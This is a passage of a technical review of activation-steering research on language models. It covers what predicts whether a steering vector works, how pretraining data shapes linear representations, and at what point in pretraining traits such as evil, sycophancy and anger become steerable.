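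The prompt experiment also shows that directional agreement can be a poor predictor of steering. Prompts with instructions produced much higher agreement. When these prompts contained no answer, a vector computed from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. But the vectors from prompts with instructions steered no better. A likely reason is that every positive prompt in a dataset told the model to show the behaviour and every negative prompt told it to avoid the behaviour. The activation differences then share whatever the instructions add, whether or not it affects the answer. Agreement is therefore comparable only between pairs with the same format. The test questions were also closer in format to the pairs without instructions, which may have put the instruction vectors at a disadvantage.

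### Is one direction too simple?

Adding the same shift to every activation can fail because different examples need shifts of different lengths or in different directions. In Braun's thesis, the lengths of the activation differences were about as tightly clustered around their average in hard datasets as in easy ones, so direction was the main problem. Braun argues that no single direction can approximate the model's representation of the hard behaviours well. Steering these behaviours may require a more flexible intervention such as h ← Wh + b, where W is a matrix, so the shift depends on the original activation h.

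The model may also have no consistent representation of these behaviours, in which case a more flexible method wouldn't help much. One result in the thesis seems to count against this. In a hard dataset, positive and negative activations overlapped along the steering direction but separated completely along the direction found by linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that also accounts for the shape of each group.

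That separation is weak evidence because Braun measured it on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifier. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, and with fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, including groups chosen at random. Separation on activations that weren't used to fit the classifier would have been much more convincing.

### Do the measures work in other models?

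In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their 38 datasets covered personas, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each dataset to build a vector and measure the activations, and the other half to measure steerability, using the same slope as Tan and colleagues. They repeated this across layers and compared four predictors of steerability.

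| Predictor | What it measures | Correlation with steerability in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Squared length of the steering vector relative to the total variance within the groups | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the differences spread over | 0.16 to 0.39 |

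The signal-to-noise ratio is ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋), where Tr Σ is the sum of a group's variances over all dimensions. Unlike d′, it includes spread in every direction, not only along the line between the means.

Pooled over all models, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Some datasets or layers might simply score high on both, so Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for each separately. They removed differences between datasets to test whether a given dataset steers better at the layers where its groups are further apart. They then removed differences between layers to test whether datasets with better separation steer better at the same layer. Both correlations were 0.74. The rank correlation after the dataset control was only 0.56, which suggests that a minority of very steerable cases strengthens the correlation of 0.74 found with that control.

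Vector length is a problem here too, because a longer vector tends to raise both steerability, measured as the effect per multiple of the raw vector, and the ratio, which has the vector's squared length in its numerator. On the persona datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than length or variance alone in five of the six models. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but steering with vectors of equal length would have been a cleaner test.

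A simulation tested why separation predicts steering. It used artificial activations that combined a known true direction with other random features, and it computed a steering vector from 400 pairs. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction. The correlation was much weaker for the number of other active features (−0.33), and there was none for how much the features overlapped. So good separation is a sign that averaging has found the right direction. But the simulation guarantees that such a direction exists, and it has no later layers, so it can't show that moving along the direction changes what a model writes.

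All these scores depend on both the model and the dataset, so a low score could mean that the model has no usable direction for a behaviour or that the pairs are badly written. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to use the same pairs for every model they compare. Directions from a sparse autoencoder don't require anyone to write pairs. For a direction of this kind, *Look Before You Steer* found that the best predictor available before steering was how closely other directions crowded around it. How often features were active together added little to the prediction.

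The evidence is also correlational, as Braun acknowledges, and as do Bhattarai and Alhanai. A coherent representation might cause both clear separation and successful steering, but some other property could too. Braun notes in the thesis that settling this would take experiments that shape a model's representations during training, and considers them infeasible for now.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

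Agreement and separation measure a behaviour as a whole, but the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the outcome of individual steering attempts. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models of about two to three billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A judge model labelled each response as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful or over-steered (the response no longer answered the prompt coherently).

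Difference-of-means vectors succeeded in only 16% to 22% of attempts, averaged over all steering strengths. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were the hardest to add, with success rates of 9% to 12%. Attempts to add personas, topics and conversational habits such as asking a clarifying question succeeded about 20% to 30% of the time.

To make a prediction, the researchers generate the first few tokens with the vector applied, then run the same text through the model without it. Any difference between the two sets of activations must come from steering. They measure how far the activations moved at several layers over the first six tokens, how much of that movement was in the vector's direction, and how this changed from token to token. A classifier made of many small decision trees uses these measurements and the steering strength to predict one of the three outcomes.

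The classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.7 on concepts absent from its training data. Macro-F1 combines precision (how many predictions of an outcome are correct) with recall (how many real cases the classifier finds), gives the three outcomes equal weight, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier caught 87% to 93% of over-steered responses but mislabelled 20% to 37% of successes as under-steered. The first two tokens supplied more than three-quarters of the useful information, and the direction in which the activations moved was more informative than the distance.

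The prediction helps in choosing a steering strength. By trying the most promising strengths first, Fan and colleagues found a successful one almost as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. But the prediction can only be made once a vector is in use, so it can't show beforehand whether a model is steerable. Some of its accuracy must also come from knowing the strength, since very strong steering usually makes the text incoherent.

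### Why a readable concept may not be controllable

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but pushing them along the probe's direction often doesn't change the model's behaviour.

In work by Billa, a linear probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of a model, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. He argues that what matters is whether the direction lines up with the model's output. If C stands for the final step from activations to logits, and that step is roughly linear, then

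C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

so v helps only if C(v) favours the target token. His measure of alignment, which applies the output matrix at intermediate layers, had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success across five models. In Gemma 2 2B, he tried to replace London with Paris. Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, did nothing.

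Some of that correlation comes from concepts with no alignment and no steering effect. When those concepts are excluded, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stays above 0.8 in three others. The approximation also ignores what later layers do to the vector. Refusal can be steered from the middle layer of a small Llama model, so a direction can be useful without pointing directly at an output token.

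Probes can also succeed for trivial reasons. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that perfectly separated two tasks at all 32 layers of Chameleon 7B, a text-and-image model, because the tasks used different words. The effect of steering was concentrated around layer 5, but the probe's accuracy did not help locate it because it was the same at every layer.

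Even a probe for the right concept may rely on features that the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into sparse-autoencoder features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap between features high on both lists and those high only for the probe was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. A steering vector taken from such a probe would partly act on features with little influence on the answer.

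In other cases the steering effect fades before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering a model towards happiness with a probe's weights at a single layer. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared after a few layers, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Steering a range of layers instead made the effect last to the output. A failure to steer at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a concept plays no part in the model's behaviour.

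That caution applies to *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), which studied a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction from 756 pairs distinguished settled outcomes from paper ones, even on new prompts written by another model. But adding the direction at layer 18 while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs did not change the median wager at any strength. The average rose by 7 to 15 francs, but it also rose when Walsh and Barkett subtracted the direction.

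The model may not use this distinction when it bets, since its unsteered choices didn't follow the human pattern either. But the steering may also have been too weak. In a separate check, it only raised the share of outcomes the model classified as settled from 14% to 20%.

A model's output language can be both read from its activations and controlled by changing them. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) steers seven models from four families. At each layer, it takes the main directions in which activations vary and chooses the one that best separates two languages, using a measure equivalent to d′ for groups of equal size. In Qwen 3.5 2B, pushing activations along this direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost none to 99%. A push of the same length in a random direction gave 3%.

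Steering from Chinese to English worked over a much wider range of layers than steering from English to Chinese, which worked well mainly in the last seven of the model's 24 layers. Reversing a vector changes neither d′ nor directional agreement, so neither measure can explain why one direction is easier. The difference must come from how the rest of the model responds to the added vector. In the other models too, steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it. English is the most common language in most pretraining data, which may make it easier to return to, but the experiments did not vary the data to test this.

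## Does pretraining data decide which concepts become directions?

If models are easier to steer towards English because they have read so much of it, they may also encode any other concept as a cleaner direction when they have read more about it. There is a theoretical argument for why language models form directions at all, and a large correlational study links linear encoding to frequency in the training data. Only a few experiments have changed the training data and measured the result.

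### Why next-token prediction favours directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) starts from a simplified picture of text in which yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "male", determine the next token. The context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is about royalty but leaves the ruler's gender open, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

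The model gives token y after context x a logit of f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last layer's activation and g(y) is the token's row in the output matrix. The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore

f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

If the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, this quantity must equal f(x)·(g(man) − g(woman)) in all of those contexts. The two differences then match in every direction that the contexts use, so gender is a single direction within that space.

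Real text breaks the assumption, since the odds after "the nurse is a" differ from those after "the plumber is a". Jiang and colleagues give another argument that doesn't need it. After "She was crowned", the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and softmax only approaches zero as f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) grows without limit, so training keeps increasing this number. If the context vectors stay fixed, learning the difference between two tokens is a two-way classification problem, and gradient descent gradually turns that difference towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. "King" and "queen" appear in the same gendered contexts as "man" and "woman", so the two differences end up parallel.

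When training also updates the context vectors, and all the vectors start equal in length and at right angles to each other, the differences between contexts converge on the same direction. Steering needs this match between activations and output tokens.

In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen probabilities, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In Llama 2 7B, the difference between French and Spanish sentences aligned better with French–Spanish word pairs than with unrelated pairs, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations.

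### Why the theory does not single out particular concepts

The argument applies equally to every concept on the list the researchers write, so it doesn't explain why models encode the link between a country and its capital linearly but not the link between a company and its chief executive. It also assumes unlimited training, a freely adjustable vector for every context, and tokens that each match exactly one combination of concepts.

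*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adds that the proofs cover only the last layer. Steering and probing usually work best in the middle layers, and the survey lists this mismatch as an open problem. Some concepts are not single directions. For example, several models represent the days of the week in a circle.

One of Jiang and colleagues' illustrations hints that data plays a role. If training covers too narrow a range of contexts, a model can learn different directions for the same concept depending on whether another concept is present. A steering vector averaged over both cases would fit neither well.

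Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive a formula for this effect in a much simpler network. It has no nonlinear steps, and its training examples vary in shape and colour. They find the direction from circles to squares among red objects, do the same among blue objects, and take the cosine α between the two. This is close to the directional agreement that predicted steerability in Llama 2. At the end of training,

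α = (1 − √(ν_in·ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in·ν_out))

Each ν measures how strongly the data encodes particular combinations of shape and colour relative to shape itself. One ν describes the inputs and the other describes the targets the network must predict. α is 0.82 if both are 0.1, and falls to 0.33 if both are 0.5. If either is zero, α is 1, which is why earlier theories of classifiers with a separate label for each concept predicted perfect alignment.

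On this account, a concept becomes a clean direction when it affects the prediction in the same way whatever else is present. The formula has no term for the amount of data, and it is hard to apply to a language model because ν is easy to define for coloured shapes but not for flattery in web text.

### Counting facts in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested frequency as the explanation. They used facts, which are easier to count than traits. "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" joins a subject to an object through a relation. Each subject needs its own answer, so no single direction can represent the relation. The researchers looked instead for a linear map, called a linear relational embedding:

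o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the subject's activation at a middle layer, o is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject. To estimate W, they average the Jacobian over eight examples. The Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The average underestimates the slope of the map, so they multiply W by a constant chosen for each relation.

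Checking whether the map reproduces the model's answers gives a score called faithfulness. It can be misleadingly high at early checkpoints, when a model gives the same answer to almost everything. Merullo and colleagues therefore prefer the causality score, which tests whether editing the subject changes the answer as intended. To turn Miles Davis into a guitarist, they take the final activation o′ for a guitarist and run the map backwards:

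s ← s + W⁺(o′ − o)

W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The causality score is the share of such edits that work. Each edit is a form of steering, but every swap uses a different vector.

The team used 24 of the dataset's 25 factual relations, ranging from countries' capitals to people's mothers. They dropped the other because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. They fitted maps to the final GPT-J model and to checkpoints of OLMo 1B and 7B, taken between 41 billion and two trillion training tokens. For OLMo, they searched the training batches for about 10,000 names and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same sequence. For GPT-J, they had to rely on counts from whole documents.

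A relation's causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of times its subjects and objects co-occurred (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). The average causality score exceeded 0.9, which the researchers treat as nearly linear, once subjects and objects co-occurred about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo 1B. The timing of those co-occurrences made little difference, and relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens were very likely to score highly by then. Passing the threshold is usually enough for a relation to be linear, but it isn't required, since some relations below it were linear too. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

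Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequency from linearity. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on one model's scores, then used it to estimate how often names appear in the other model's training data. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Estimated count | Tested on | Using linearity scores | Using the model's log-probabilities | Always guessing the average |
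|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo 7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject and object together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject and object together | OLMo 7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The linearity scores clearly help estimate how often an object appears in GPT-J's data. They are much less useful for estimating co-occurrences, which the thresholds are based on, and in OLMo they barely beat guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. For the constellation Boötes, the method estimated 974,550 occurrences when there were 2,817.

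### Is frequency the cause?

Merullo and colleagues did not change any training data, and they say they cannot draw causal conclusions because pretraining extra models for comparison would have cost too much.

Models also recall frequent facts more accurately. Causality correlated with accuracy at 0.74 when the prompt included five examples, so a linear map might be a by-product of knowing the facts well. The relation between stars and constellations is evidence against this explanation. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. Each star co-occurred with its constellation only about 21 times on average. A model can therefore know facts without encoding them linearly, although only one other relation, between products and companies, showed a similarly large gap between accuracy and causality.

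Frequency may matter because it makes an answer prominent in the model's representation of the subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, gave OLMo 3 7B prompts that named no relation, such as "France is known for". They used the activation for "France" to estimate which words the model was most likely to produce. Across 28 relations, the rank of the model's eventual answer on this list predicted faithfulness, which is how often a linear map matches the model's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Faithfulness was 87.5% for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. Frequent co-occurrence could make capitals prominent, but these results don't show that it does.

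Some relations score highly because their answers are easy to guess. When asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without using any information about the person. Gender is also easy to predict because the dataset has only two answers for it.

Low scores can also come from the method. Earlier work relied on the Jacobian of a few examples and did not find a linear signal in the answers' output vectors. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps to many more examples per relation and found a signal in all five models it tested. So some rare relations may look nonlinear because eight examples are too few to find the map.

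Counting each relation separately may also be a mistake. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both pick out a general "country of" property. If relations share a map, text about food could strengthen the encoding of capitals without adding to their co-occurrence count.

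The link with frequency was weaker outside factual relations. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was 0.42. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure of how often text expresses these relations. It would be even worse for sycophancy, which is a pattern in how someone responds and has no pair of names to search for. A steering vector for sycophancy is also one fixed direction, whereas a linear relational embedding maps each subject to its own answer. We therefore can't use the figure of 1,000 co-occurrences to estimate how much flattery a model must be trained on before its sycophancy can be steered.

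### Removing the direct evidence

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, did alter the statistics, although they worked with word embeddings, which give each word one vector based only on the words that appear near it. Such a model approximately learns

log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

for each pair of words i and j. This compares how often the words occur together with how often they would by chance. In embeddings from Wikipedia, the months form a circle in calendar order. The researchers deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics, and the circle survived in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions.

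The order of the months survived because other words carry the same information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words were not.

At least one kind of structure therefore does not require direct co-occurrence. This may not hold for arbitrary facts, because a model can learn roughly where December falls in the year from text about winter sports, but it can learn who someone's mother is from little besides a direct statement. The months also show that a well-organised concept can be hard to steer with one vector, since moving around a circle from March to June takes a different vector from moving from June to September.

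### How a direction for truth can form

Many language models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this direction forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that recognises one false claim can then better predict the next one.

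They tested this with a transformer that had one attention layer and learned from sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. "France, Paris, Churchill, British" would be an example. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are many possible attributes, recognising which kind of sequence it is reading reduces the model's loss on the last token by

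H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the sequences are false, about 0.08 bits when 1% are false, and zero when all are true.

When 1% of the training sequences were false, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. A direction for truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, roughly when the model became less confident after a false statement. This order fits *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), which found that interventions on factual concepts lower accuracy at early checkpoints and raise it at later ones.

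Memorisation comes first because the mechanism uses the attribute the model has memorised for a subject. The model combines this attribute with the one given in the text, with opposite signs. The two largely cancel when they match, which leaves a short activation, but the activation stays long when they differ. The model then rescales every activation to a standard length, which converts the difference in length into one that a linear classifier can detect. The rescaling also makes predictions sharper after a true statement.

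The truth direction formed later when fewer of the training sequences were false, but it still formed when only 0.1% were. With no false sequences, it never formed in models whose weights were all trained, so in this setting the data determines whether the direction exists. Transformers with two to nine layers, trained on factual English sentences, went through the same two phases.

These experiments varied the number of falsehoods in the training data, but the two statements in a sequence were always either both true or both false. Scattering the same number of falsehoods at random would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

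The evidence that real text has this pattern is also limited. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a merger did not go ahead would count as "false", so the figure is weak evidence about false claims.

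The behaviour of Llama 3 8B is more persuasive evidence. Putting two false sentences before a factual one made the right answer about 4.6 times less likely than putting two true sentences there. Adding a difference-of-means vector for truth at layer 11 tended to make the right answer more likely again.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* examines behaviour closer to what people want to steer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points, and the team trained two models at each level.

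They expected more toxic text to give toxicity a more distinct direction. A model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap, and pushing along one then disturbs the others. They measure this as entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between a concept's direction v_i and any other:

entanglement = max |v_i·v_j|, over all j ≠ i

In a toy transformer with 12 features and only four dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the rest, and giving it more training data brought its entanglement closer to the others' average. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) also found that the angles between concepts changed with how much of an artificial command language small models saw in training, from 4% to 64%, and with the width of the model.

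In the OLMo models, raising the share of forum text in the training data from 0 to 25% increased the average accuracy of toxicity probes by about one percentage point. The gain was concentrated in some attention heads that became especially accurate. Li and colleagues then used inference-time intervention to push 30 heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% forum text, which gave the best results. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary text means more damage to the model.

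| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
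| 10% forum text | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic on both tests at all three strengths. But the same nominal strength did more damage to the 4chan-trained model, so it is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. At a loss of 2.85 to 2.88, the benefit of toxic training data was large on ToxiGen, where the 4chan-trained model's toxicity was 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8, and small or absent on Real Toxicity Prompts, where it was 14.3 against 13.3.

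When toxic forum text made up more than 10% of the pretraining data, the steered models became more toxic again on ToxiGen, although the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity.

The models shared an architecture and the same clean text, so the added 4chan data very likely caused the difference in their steerability. But 4chan differs from ordinary web pages in slang, subject matter and format as well as toxicity, and adding it increased the training data from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion. Training another model with the same amount of harmless forum text would help show whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

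## When during pretraining does a model become steerable?

The 4chan experiment compared finished models, so it can't show when during training their steerability began to differ. Checkpoints from a single training run can show the timing, but two checkpoint studies seem to disagree. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* found that steering a model towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had working steering vectors for three traits after about 0.2% of Olmo 3's pretraining.

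### Steering emotions in CrystalCoder

She and colleagues used CrystalCoder, a seven-billion-parameter model of English text and code, and took a checkpoint about every 15,000 training steps. These checkpoints could continue text but not hold a conversation. When they told an untuned checkpoint that it was stupid and that they no longer liked it, it replied with an advertisement for a band's new album. They therefore fine-tuned every checkpoint briefly on conversations before steering it. The amount of fine-tuning is unclear, because they describe using a tenth of their conversation data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the settings they list would process only about half a million.

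To find a vector for anger, they took short scenarios that GPT-4 had written. In each contrastive pair, one scenario would make most people angry, such as someone cutting in line, and the other suits a different emotion, such as receiving an unexpected compliment. Each prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about the intensity of the emotion. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token, subtracted one from the other, and normalised the differences. Their steering vector v is the first principal component, the direction in which the differences vary most. They also measured how strongly a new activation h points in that direction with an inner product:

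score = h·v

For anger, this score looked like noise in every layer before 48% of training. After 68% it was above 0.8 in the upper layers.

The researchers steered the model by adding a fixed multiple of the steering vector v at each of the last ten layers. ChatGPT then rated the anger in the reply, using the steered reply of CrystalChat, the finished assistant, as the reference for 10 out of 10. The ratings rose sharply about 68% of the way through training. Fear also became steerable relatively early, but sadness, surprise and disgust took longer, and the results for those three were still inconclusive at the end of training. Long before the steering vector worked, the model could express anger when the prompt called for it.

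Steering towards correct answers also came late. On two sets of school science questions, it improved accuracy only at the final checkpoint.

She and colleagues suggest that a model can represent a concept before positive and negative examples are far enough apart for a single direction to control it. In support, they found that the first principal component initially explained about as much variance as the next few, but came to dominate as pretraining continued. This fits Bhattarai and Alhanai's finding that better-separated behaviours are easier to steer in finished models. The suggestion doesn't explain why separation would take so much longer in CrystalCoder than in Olmo 3.

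### Tracing personas through Olmo 3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not fine-tune their checkpoints. They built a steering vector for each of four traits at each of 17 checkpoints, using filtered continuations about someone named Alex, and scaled the steering strength to the length of the model's activations.

After 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was too incoherent to build any vector. After 8.4 billion, the text was coherent enough in the evil and humorous tests, but the continuations didn't show the trait. At 12.6 billion, the team could build vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, and all three worked. The table shows how many points each vector added to the judge's trait score at selected checkpoints. Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

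| Tokens seen | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion | No vector | No vector | No vector | No vector |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | No vector |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
| 83.9 billion | +18.6 | +7.6 (n.s.) | +25.6 | +5.3 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 1.25 trillion | +16.6 | +22.1 | +31.5 | +2.1 (n.s.) |
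| 5.93 trillion | +19.0 | +30.4 | +32.0 | +8.9 |
| 6.08 trillion (final base model) | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

The paper describes the effect of steering toward evil as levelling off by about 12 billion tokens. But it was only about nine points at 21 billion, so the plateau may have begun later, at around 29 billion. The effect then varied between 10 and 20 points with no clear trend. Two measurements of the final base model gave 11 and 16 points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

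The results for impoliteness are the best evidence that steerability begins early in pretraining. The steering effect for this trait was significant at all 15 checkpoints from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, and it more than doubled by the last one. For evil and sycophancy, the effect was not significant at 21 billion tokens, the checkpoint right after 12.6 billion. For sycophancy, it was also not significant at three later checkpoints.

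Humour barely emerged, but the team steered towards it with a coefficient of 0.3 at layer 20 and towards the other traits with 0.5 at layer 16, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Apertus, their second model, was also easier to steer towards humour than Olmo 3 was. Olmo 3 may therefore be hard to steer towards humour with these settings, rather than humour being a trait that all models learn late.

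Steering visibly changed the model's text early in pretraining, after 21 billion tokens. Without steering, the model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by saying that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. The judge scored the steered text 90 for evil and 62 for coherence.

A model early in pretraining might produce strange text under any strong steering, so the controls with random vectors and shuffled labels matter most at early checkpoints. The researchers tested both controls at five checkpoints, with three random seeds each. At the same layer and strength, the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as those of the controls. The controls never noticeably raised evil scores and usually lowered sycophancy scores. The early effects therefore depended on the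 direction of the vector.

The onset at 12.6 billion tokens is an upper limit. At the two earlier checkpoints, the model couldn't write the text needed to build a vector, so nobody knows whether one would have worked. Building the vectors from human-written text might reveal an earlier onset.

### How the vectors change during pretraining

The direction for each trait kept changing long after it became usable. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of about 73 degrees. This is still far above chance, since random pairs of directions in Olmo 3 7B's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. The vectors changed most early in pretraining and then gradually settled.

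A low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the model's concept of evil changed. Training changes the weights that write to the residual stream and the weights that read from it, so a concept can move to another direction and keep the same effect on the output. Even within one model, vectors for the same concept can point in different directions if they are built from different kinds of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three evil vectors for the final base model, one each from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. All three steered the model, although the cosine between each pair was below 0.5.

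The vectors are averages over text the model wrote, and that text also changed during pretraining. Early in pretraining, sadism became a more common motive in the evil continuations from both Olmo 3 and Apertus. Olmo 3's sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid a problem by being indirect, but Apertus showed no such trend. The early vectors still had some effect on the finished assistant, though usually a weaker one than later vectors.

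CrystalCoder's emotion vectors changed suddenly near the checkpoints where steering began to work. Olmo 3's vectors, which come from averages rather than principal components, changed more smoothly.

### Converting both results to tokens

The percentages in the two studies don't measure the same thing. In the CrystalCoder study, step 15,000 is 7.00% of training, which implies a total of about 214,000 steps. CrystalCoder had three stages of pretraining, and the documentation for LLM360's *CrystalChat* lists 214,387 as the last step of the second stage. The CrystalCoder study's percentages therefore appear to cover only that stage.

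According to the documentation for IFM's *CrystalCoder*, the model had already read 345 billion tokens of text in its first stage. The second stage added 927 billion tokens of text and code, so the 68% mark corresponds to

345 + 0.68 × 927 ≈ 975 billion tokens

*LLM360* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2023) gives the total for all three stages as 1,382 billion tokens. If the percentages referred to that total, the onset would be at 940 billion tokens, which makes little difference.

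| | CrystalCoder, anger | Olmo 3 7B, evil |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen by the first checkpoint tested | About 410 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Tokens seen when steering began to work | About 975 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Share of all pretraining tokens | About 71% | About 0.2% |

Steering first worked in CrystalCoder after about 77 times as many tokens as in Olmo 3. CrystalCoder's checkpoints were also about 65 billion tokens apart, so even if they had started at zero, the entire period in which Olmo 3 became steerable would have fallen between the first two.

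### What could explain the gap?

The token budget can't be the explanation. By its first tested checkpoint, CrystalCoder had been trained on more than 30 times as many tokens as Olmo 3 had when it became steerable. Apertus could be steered towards evil and impoliteness at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. Most of CrystalCoder's second stage was code, but if text and code were mixed evenly throughout that stage, it had been trained on about 580 billion tokens of ordinary text by the 68% mark. Measuring progress as a share of the planned total widens the gap.

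The choice of concept is unlikely to be a full explanation either. Impoliteness, which includes a rude or hostile tone, is the Olmo 3 trait closest to anger, and it had become steerable by 12.6 billion tokens. But the two differ, and steering towards anger seems easy to overdo. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards joy kept text fluent, while steering towards anger turned it into mostly garbled profanity.

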